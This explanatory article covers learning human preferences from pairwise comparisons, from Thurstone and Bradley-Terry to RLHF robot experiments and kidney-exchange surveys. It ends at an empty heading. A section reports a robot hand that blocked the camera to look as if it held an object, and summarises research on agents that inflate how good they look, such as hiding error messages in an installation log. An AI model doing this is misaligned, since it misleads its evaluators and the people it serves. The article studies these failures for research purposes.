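# Learning human volition from pairwise comparisons: methods, assumptions and failure cases

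## How comparisons are turned into an estimate of what someone wants

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons is a family of statistical methods for estimating what people want from choices between two options at a time. A person picks the better of two meals, or of two chatbot answers. After enough picks, an analyst fits a model that gives every option a numerical score, with higher scores for the options people tend to choose. Psychologists developed the methods in the 1920s to measure qualities that no instrument could measure, such as how good a piece of handwriting is. Food scientists and market researchers adopted them later, and chess ratings use a closely related method. AI developers now use the same methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, a function that scores an AI system's outputs, to human comparisons, and then train the system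 to produce outputs that score highly.

Statisticians understand the arithmetic well. What the scores measure is a harder matter, and it depends first on what it means to want something.

### Volition and three kinds of preference

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very capable AI should aim at, introduced the word "volition" with a pair of boxes. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, yet there is a plain sense in which he wants B, and a friend who knows where the diamond is and hands him A has not helped him much. Volition, then, is what a person wants in the sense that a system acting for them ought to serve. (Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.)

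Most cases are messier than Fred's, which a single fact settles. Suppose a library app offers a reader called Nora a thriller and a history book each evening, and she picks the thriller on 22 of 30 evenings. A model fitted to those choices ranks thrillers above history, and that ranking is her inferred preference. When asked, she says she would like to read more history, which is her stated preference. She then thinks it over, notices that she reads at eleven at night and falls asleep over the history books, and decides that she wants thrillers on weeknights and history on holidays. This is her reflective preference, meaning what she would endorse after more information, time and thought, and it differs from the other two. The app could not have inferred it from her choices, because none of them had anything to do with holidays.

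Economists draw a similar line between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, describes stated preferences as leaning towards ideals and socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences as shaped by context and trade-offs. So neither is automatically a person's real preference. Nora may want to read more history partly out of vanity, and she may have spent the month reading thrillers partly because she was tired.

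Reflective preference is also difficult because it depends on when the person judges. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of a course of events, still supports how it went and would not have preferred a readily available alternative. Nora may judge the month of thrillers differently next week than at seventy, and the definition does not specify which judgment counts.

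### Why designers ask for comparisons

Nora could instead rate each book from 1 to 5, which looks simpler and gives a number straight away, but people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared items in pairs produced rankings that matched the group's somewhat better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for those who gave scores.

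Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Comparisons don't require a shared scale, so choosing one option over another means the same thing whether the judge is harsh or lenient. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that a single rater's harshness can drift over time, which comparisons also avoid.

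People also typically compare faster than they score, and with less noise in each answer. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using a variety of tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) similarly reports that raters worked faster and agreed more closely when they compared how well captions fit images. But a comparison conveys less information than a score because it records only which of two options someone chose. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that comparisons give the better estimate when their noise is low enough to make up for the lost information.

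Instead of collecting comparisons or scores, a designer could let people write down what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested written prompts for an AI agent against choices, and as few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt. Participants often misjudged which method was more accurate and picked the worse one. However, the study judged the methods by how well they predict, and even a very good prediction of Nora's next pick might not settle whether the app should be offering her the history.

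Goldberger and Rudi point out that ratings carry information about the average quality of the items and comparisons carry none, so that information can't be recovered from comparisons. Nora may love both books or find both dull, and her pick would look the same. This does no harm for their purpose, which is finding the best few items in a pool, but it could matter a good deal for a system that is supposed to serve her. Comparing two things side by side may also exaggerate small differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons amplified unimportant features such as tone when language models did the judging.

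### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce

The founding paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by the psychologist Thurstone, starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. A judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens twice may give different verdicts. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are. If one wins 95 times in 100, the distance between them must be large compared with the variation in the judge's impressions, and if it wins 55 times, the distance must be small. To turn percentages into distances, he assumed that each specimen produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that the judge picks the specimen with the higher impression at that moment. He allowed no "equal" answers and had no outside standard to check the judge against. He noted in a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*,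 that the percentages are proportions of similar judgments, not of correct ones.

The version most people now use came from taste testing. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalled that he came to the problem through sensory tests, where people judge more easily and tire less with only a few samples. He and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, having developed it independently of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had used it for chess in the late 1920s.

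In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce gave the model a behavioural foundation. His choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions the standard objection, known as the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, so the car's share falls from a half to a third, though nothing the commuter cares about has changed. Two-option questions hide this problem because the number of options never varies, but it reappears when someone uses the fitted scores to predict choices from a longer list.

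### The Bradley–Terry model and how to fit it

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen derivations. One of the shortest, from 1955, uses odds. If A beats B 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Assume that odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Pick any option as a reference, give it the score 0, and let the score of every other option be its log odds of beating the reference. The log odds for any pair are then just the difference between the two scores. Writing a and b for the scores of A and B:

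log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = a − b

Solving for the probability gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)) = σ(a − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions leads to nearly the same model as Bradley–Terry. It treats each impression as the option's score plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is Thurstone's model. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side, the result is exactly Bradley–Terry. In Hamilton and colleagues' psychological interpretation, an impression that averages many small stimuli will follow the bell curve, while one that takes the strongest of them will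 typically follow the Gumbel distribution. Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in applications.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record (the likelihood) is a product with one factor for each comparison:

L = product of σ(winner's score − loser's score)

An analyst finds the scores that maximise the logarithm of the likelihood. Setting the slope to zero shows that, at the best fit, the number of comparisons each option won equals the number expected under the model. So for a given schedule of comparisons, the scores depend only on how many comparisons each option won, not on which rivals it beat.

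The search can fail to find a finite best fit. If Nora chooses the thriller every time, raising its score always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that a finite best fit exists if and only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group contains an option that beat one in the other. Analysts often avoid this problem by adding a small penalty on large scores.

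Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, and the fitted model predicts 116. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but the fitted scores give version 3 a 62% chance of beating version 4, based on how each did against the versions they were both compared with. The model needs only n − 1 free numbers to describe all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n options, including pairs that nobody compared.

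A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function, usually a neural network, that computes a score from the text of a prompt and a response. The likelihood is the same, but the function can also score responses that nobody has compared.

### Three books

Say Nora's app now has a thriller (A), a history (B) and a book of poems (C). She picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each percentage corresponds to a score gap of about 1, so A's score is about 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that she will pick A over C about 88% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, because 73% is odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 2.7 × 2.7 is about 7.3, or 88%.

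Then the app offers her A against C, and she picks A, the thriller, only 60% of the time, perhaps because poems are short and she is tired. No three scores can produce 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 60% for A over C, so the fit can only approximate them. If the app offers all three pairs equally often, the wins, counted as shares of each pairing, are 0.73 + 0.60 = 1.33 for A, 0.27 + 0.73 = 1.00 for B and 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67 for C. B's score is halfway between the other two. Let g be the gap between B's score and each of the others. A's expected wins must equal its actual wins, so σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.33, where σ is the logistic function, and g is about 0.46. The fitted scores predict 61%, 61% and 72%, each about 12 percentage points off.

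| Pair | Nora's choices | Fit, all pairs equally often | Fit, A–C ten times as often | Fit, A–C never offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 61% | 56% | 73% |
| B over C | 73% | 61% | 56% | 73% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 62% | 88% |

Nora's tastes are the same in every column. Only the schedule changes, and the app's designer sets the schedule.

A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose a reader compares each pair of three books equally often and picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. Every book then wins half its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for either book in every pair, as it would for someone who chose at random.

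### What the scores leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every score changes none of the model's predictions, because the model uses only the differences between scores. Analysts therefore choose the zero point by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero, so a score of 0 does not mean the person is indifferent to an option, and a positive score does not mean the option is good.

The unit of the scale is also a convention. A gap of 1 between two scores means the higher-scored option is chosen 73% of the time, so the scores measure the strength of a preference relative to the size of the chooser's errors. If the strength of someone's desires and the size of their errors both doubled, their choices would look exactly the same. A careful person with a slight preference can show a wider gap than a distracted person with a strong one, so it is risky to compare the gaps of different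 people. Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and used as its unit the spread in impressions of a single specimen or, in his simplest case, a spread he assumed to be equal for all specimens.

If the spreads are unequal, the estimated distances will be wrong. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Judges' impressions of B spread one and a half times as widely as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C spread one and a half times as widely as those of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often, yet the true distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. An analyst who assumes equal spreads would conclude that the two distances are the same.

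Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes an ambiguity with more serious consequences. A pair can split 50–50 because the two options are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that people rarely notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and writes the log odds of a choice as

log odds = default tendency + attention × difference in value

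Choices show how often people pick each option, but not how much attention they paid or how strongly they preferred one option to another. People who ignore a large difference between two options split evenly between them, just as they would if they paid full attention and there were no difference. Xing proves that for any ranking of the options, some set of default tendencies makes that ranking consistent with the data. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity, but another kind of evidence might. Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer.

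### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when comparison data fit the Bradley–Terry model and what an analyst gets when they do not. The data fit exactly when every option can be given a single positive number such that the odds of one option beating another equal the ratio of their numbers, a restatement of the odds rule. They also show that the model holds if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two separate, independent draws. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A developer who takes winners from one text generator and losers from a worse one meets this condition, while one who makes each winner by editing the loser probably breaks it. Neither setup requires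 anyone to want anything, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the scores describe a person's preferences.

Their main theorem describes what the fit converges to when the data break the model. Maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero only when they match. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, and the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry approximation that is closest under those weights. Changing the schedule changes the weights and can therefore change the fit, which is why the columns of Nora's table differ.

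Pukdee and colleagues checked this on simulated data. They built two sets of choice probabilities with the same best-fitting scores, one that obeyed the model and one that didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to those best-fitting scores in both sets. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices obeyed the model and 6.6 when they didn't, a difference that an analyst who looked only at the scores would have missed.

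The closest approximation can even put the wrong option first. In a version of Xing's example using Nora's books, she picks the thriller over the history 60% of the time, the thriller over the poems 60% of the time, and the history over the poems 88% of the time. She favours the thriller over either rival, but the fit ranks the history first. When every pair comes up equally often, the fitted order is the order of total wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The history collects 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 wins, and the thriller collects 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) holds that such distortions are most severe for plain win–loss records, which most preference datasets contain.

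The model fits some real data better than others. In Bradley's experience, it usually fitted food and consumer tests well, and when it did not, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. If the model were exactly right, sampling noise would make about 2.5% of the variation in the log odds look circular. The actual figure was 4.2%, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. A single score per chatbot therefore captures nearly all of the pattern in these votes but cannot reproduce them exactly. The cause of the extra circularity is unclear, since pooling many voters and prompts can create circles by itself.

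A small misfit doesn't rule out errors, because some errors don't affect the fit. Suppose every voter gives a confident tone the same bonus, whatever the content. The bonus is added to each option's score, so the data satisfy Bradley–Terry perfectly even though the scores measure quality plus confidence. Xing proves that this holds for any bias that attaches a fixed amount to each option.

Pooling people's comparisons can also hide disagreement between them. Bradley describes an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, with each judge comparing every pair five times. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. When the results are pooled, the three diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and the standard test shows no sign of a preference. Thurstone warned in 1927 that combining judges'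 results is safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

Separating the groups is difficult when the records do not show who made each choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, states that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of annotator behind a dataset, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more options. Fang and colleagues report a partial exception when there are exactly two groups, there are at least five options and every pair is compared. Both groups' scores can then be recovered in all but special cases. Much about mixtures of more than two groups remains unresolved.

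### The assumptions

To read a fitted score as a measure of somebody's volition, a designer has to assume all of the following.

1. A preference exists. The person has a view before the question arrives and does not put one together while answering.
2. The preference is stable. The same person, given the same pair next week, would lean the same way.
3. One score per option captures it. There are no circles of the kind psychologists have recorded, and no option is better in one setting and worse in another unless the model includes the setting.
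4. Errors follow the assumed noise. Slips are random, they are as large for one pair as for any other, and they become more common as the options get closer in value.
5. The chooser can see what matters. Differences that would change the choice are visible in the time and with the knowledge the chooser has.
6. The wanted option is on offer. A forced choice between two bad options still produces a winner, and the model scores it like any other.
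7. Different choosers can be pooled. Their scores are similar enough for the average to describe somebody.
8. Choosing an option means endorsing it. Nora's 22 thrillers count as 22 votes for thrillers, and not as a record of how tired she was.

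## A simulated robot trained on comparisons of short video clips

The experiments that brought pairwise comparisons into modern AI used simulated robots and old video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward. That works for a game with a score, but some goals, such as a backflip, are easy to recognise and hard to write down. In OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers report spending two hours on a reward formula for a backflip. The robot trained on it flipped less elegantly than one trained on less than an hour of human comparisons.

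Other researchers had already trained agents on comparisons in simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues made the method practical for deep neural networks, because people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

### The training loop

Three processes run side by side. The agent acts in the simulator, at first randomly, and trains to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts. Meanwhile, the software takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the software discards pairs the person could not compare. It then refits the reward model to the comparisons, and the agent continues training with the new version.

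The reward model scores each moment of a clip from what the agent observes and does. The sum of these scores is the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues made one change to that model. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the standard model predicts almost no mistakes when one option is far better than the other, and real people still make them.

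To decide which pairs to ask about, the researchers fitted several reward models, usually three, each to a different random sample of the comparisons. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most, because people's answers about them were likely to be informative. The researchers called this rule crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The rule also sets the schedule of comparisons, which can change the scores whenever people's choices don't fit the model, as with Nora's books.

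People also had to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When the researchers fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys.

### Results, and where learning fell short

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
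| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |
| Eight standard robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed |

The Atari games were harder than the robotics tasks. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent did not match ordinary training even when a simulated labeller used the real score to make the comparisons. On the normal version of Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than ordinary training. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from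 the score, whereas people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

These results are good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already decided on. For most of the standard tasks, contractors followed written instructions, which an appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reproduces. With the one-legged robot, for instance, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to break ties by its height. The researchers could then check the result against the simulator's own reward. The backflip had no such reward, so the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it.

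According to the appendix, the researchers also removed a penalty on large torques, meaning hard twisting at the joints, from the original rewards for the robotics tasks. A person watching a clip can't see torque and so can't take it into account.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

Some gaps between the goal and what the video shows are harder to foresee. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have a grip. The evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, so training produced more of them.

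The evaluators' choices may still have fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the method also assumes that the chooser can see what matters, and that assumption failed. Like Fred asking for box A, the evaluators picked something other than what they wanted. Nothing in their comparisons could show the difference, so more comparisons of the same footage would not have helped. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

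*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this kind of failure. It assumes that a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares clips by the value they expect given that belief. The standard fit ignores the belief, so with unlimited data it recovers a score for how good the behaviour looks to the person, and the agent then trains to maximise that score.

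Suppose, for illustration, that a successful grasp is worth 10 and a failed one 0. If the hand tries to grasp the object in full view of the camera, it succeeds half the time, so the attempt is worth 5 on average, and viewers value it at 5. If the hand blocks the camera instead, it never holds the object, but viewers think there is a 90% chance that it does. Blocking the camera is therefore worth 0, but viewers value it at 9, so an agent trained on their comparisons will block the camera.

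The main theorem rests on a simple piece of bookkeeping. On average, for any way of behaving:

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimation − underestimation

The last two terms are the average amounts by which the viewer rates the behaviour too high and too low. If training settles on behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, then overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means making good work visible in a way that makes the work itself worse. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who describes last week's work in such detail at the weekly meeting that no time is left to discuss the next steps.

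Their main examples concern an agent that installs software while a user reads the log. In one, the user trusts a log with no error messages too much, so the agent learns to suppress them. In the other, the user is too suspicious of a log with no output, so the agent learns to fill it with detail that the user would rather not read.

Modelling a person's beliefs can sometimes correct for what they can't see, but not always, even if the analyst knows those beliefs exactly. In the example with the suspicious user, the analyst can work out the true values from the choices, up to the usual arbitrary constant. In the example with the trusting user, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the analyst can learn only an average value for the two cases, however much data there is. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in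 which the ordinary fit never led to the best behaviour. A fit that allowed for the user's limited view did so in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The simulated user's beliefs were set by the researchers. An analyst would have to guess the beliefs of real people, so it is probably easier to give them a better view, as OpenAI did with the white lines.

### What people judge when they compare clips

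Even someone who sees everything has to decide what makes one clip better than another. In Christiano and colleagues' formula, a clip's value is the sum of the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape carries a penalty, so the first clip has the higher sum, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

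Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When chance plays no part:

regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (reward in the clip + best total possible from its end)

If every move in a clip was the best one available, its regret is zero.

The two readings can rank the same clips in opposite orders. For example, suppose a delivery van moves along a single row of squares. Each move lowers its total reward by 1, and reaching the goal, four squares to the right, raises it by 50. Each of the two squares to the van's left holds a coin worth 1, which the van can collect once. The best plan is to drive straight to the goal, for a total of 50 − 4 = 46. In one clip the van moves two squares left and picks up both coins, and in the other it moves two squares right.

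| | Two squares left, over the coins | Two squares right, towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best total possible from the end | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 46 − (0 + 44) = 2 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |

The clip with the coins is better by 2 if clips are scored by the sum of rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. If clips are scored by regret, the other clip is better by 2, so the 88% prediction applies to that clip instead.

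Suppose people judge by regret, but an analyst assumes they judge by sums of rewards and fits a value for each move and each coin. Both clips contain two moves, so only the coins can explain the choices, and the analyst would conclude from this pair alone that a coin is worth −1. A van trained on that value would pass up coins even when collecting them had no drawback, although the people who compared the clips had nothing against coins. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of misreading regret as reward in this way, on the grounds that regret describes people's judgments better than the sums of rewards that much recent work assumes.

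The evidence for that comes from a delivery game much like the example. Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk the rules, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate both the sum and the regret for every clip. The regret model assigned people's actual choices a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 57%, compared with 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for a coin toss. Regret therefore describes the choices modestly better, but both models leave a good deal of the variation unexplained. In small samples, fits based on regret also led to near-perfect driving more often, though both kinds of fit produced near-perfect driving with enough comparisons.

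Sums of rewards have another weakness because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 2 to the value of every move changes no prediction about clips of equal length. In a task that ends at a goal, though, it can reverse the best behaviour, because a move that scored −1 now scores 1, and the van gets the highest total by never arriving. Regret does not have this problem, since it depends on which behaviour is best. To help the sum-of-rewards fit, Knox and colleagues collected extra comparisons that included clips in which the van finished early. Without these, the fit produced driving that was worse than random moves.

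Judging by regret is harder for people because they have to know what the best behaviour would have been. When luck is involved, someone might reasonably judge either the outcome or the decision. For example, a lottery ticket can win and still have been a bad purchase. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question influences which they do. Christiano and colleagues had already told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which points towards judging by the sum of rewards.

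### What people think the robot can do

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, but a person may doubt that the robot will ever achieve it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The short road is better if the car never slips, but a slip there would be disastrous. The paper proposes that people judge a move by how well things would turn out if the car then drove as competently as they expect it to.

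They tested whether such expectations affect choices, using clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one fast and one more cautious. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded inattentive participants. Those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). However, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

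A person's opinion of the car is therefore part of the hidden context, the things that affect a choice but are not in the data. Two people who want the same thing from a journey might pick opposite clips because only one of them expects the car to crash, and a reward model would treat this as a difference in taste. The comparisons could also go out of date. If people chose the long road because the car was clumsy, their choices would still count in favour of the long road after the car had improved.

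Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative recordings of the agent's current behaviour before they make any comparisons. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a developer picks misleading footage to get the answers it wants. The evidence that accurate beliefs lead to better agents comes from simulations on a small grid with dangerous cliffs. The researchers paired agents that made 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of their moves at random with simulated labellers who assumed one of those rates. An accurate assumption gave the best results for three of the four agents, in some cases narrowly. For the agent with 10% random moves, results were better when the labeller assumed it made none.

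### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

When people's choices don't match the model, a developer can look for a better model or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in the delivery game. They taught one group of ten people to work out each clip's "score so far", which is the sum of rewards. They taught another ten to work out the "biggest possible final score", which puts two clips with the same starting point in the same order as regret does. Both groups practised on sample pairs, with feedback on whether their choices followed the rule. Each person then compared 50 pairs, as did a control group of ten who had learned the game but no rule.

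Each group's choices matched the rule it had learned significantly better than the control group's choices did. When the researchers fitted a reward function to the comparisons, driving improved for the regret group but got worse for the sum-of-rewards group. They attribute the worse driving to the difficulty of recovering a reward function from sums. In a follow-up, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then compared clips from a spaceship game. The sum-of-rewards lesson carried over, but the regret lesson had no significant effect, probably because learning the rule and then a second game was tiring.

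A lighter intervention changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people's choices follow the sum of rewards slightly more closely than asking which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the underlying preference. Their experiments can't establish this, because the researchers had taught the participants how much each thing in the game was worth. They also asked the trained groups which path had the higher score so far, or the higher possible final score, rather than which path they preferred. Both of those questions have correct answers, so the closer fit shows that people can apply a rule they have been taught.

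In a survey at the end, participants rated how often they had agreed with their group's rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the sum-of-rewards group. The spaceship experiment produced a similar gap, 6.6 against 4.8. So people in the sum-of-rewards groups often applied a rule they disagreed with, and doing so made their choices fit the model better.

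This training changes people's answers. The new answers measure a preference only if people accept the rule as a fair account of what they want. The regret groups mostly seem to have accepted it, but the sum-of-rewards groups did not. This may not matter to a developer who already knows the goal and only needs people to spot which clip comes closer to it. But a developer using the comparisons to find out what people want would largely learn the rule they were trained to use.

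## Choosing which patient receives a kidney

In most of the robot experiments, the researchers already knew the goal, so they could check what the agent had learned from the comparisons. No such check exists for which of two sick people should get a kidney. An overlapping group of researchers has been asking members of the public this question since 2016, and their studies are relevant to several assumptions behind a fitted score, especially that preferences are stable.

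### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange matches these patient-donor pairs with each other and swaps their donors. Algorithms do this matching in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Often, several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants. For example, a pair with a type-A patient and a type-B donor might be able to swap with either of two pairs that have a type-B patient and a type-A donor. Either way, two patients get a kidney and a third does not. A basic algorithm picks arbitrarily, but real exchanges use priority weights, which a committee usually sets.

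In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to get the weights from the public instead. They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9) and having dependents (18 to 5).

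The researchers then gave each of the top three characteristics two possible values, which made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, taking about seven minutes on average. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 pooled comparisons. They reported each profile's score as a positive strength, so the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of choosing one patient over the other.

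| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one a month | none major | 1.000 |
| 30 | one a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | five a day | none major | 0.103 |
| 70 | one a month | none major | 0.070 |
| 30 | five a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | one a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | five a day | none major | 0.011 |
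| 70 | five a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The first patient's strength is more than four times the second's, which means only that the model predicts people will choose the first patient 81% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it doesn't follow that saving the first patient is four times as important.

Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the patients' profiles. Among the solutions with that many transplants, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total strength. The researchers used the strengths only to break ties because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another.

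They tested this in 20 simulated runs of an exchange, each covering five years. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs overall with or without the weights. It matched every profile about equally often without the weights, but adding them made it match the most preferred profile nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Replacing the strengths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed the matches, so only the ranking mattered for this purpose.

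Some evidence suggests that the ranking reflects what people think. In the first survey, more people named health behaviour than general health, and in the second, respondents counted heavy drinking against a patient more heavily than skin cancer. But the second survey included only two ages, so it can't show how people would treat a patient of 50. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say the people who set such weights should have expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, and that patients, donors and surgeons should take part.

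A single ranking also hides disagreement among participants, some of whom chose the heavy drinker over the patient with cancer. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) proposed fitting a distribution of preferences to the same answers and drawing new weights from it whenever a pair joins the exchange. In simulation, the patients who got kidneys then ranked higher on average in the drawn preferences, but this measure favored the method because it used those same preferences to choose the patients.

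### Asking the same people ten times

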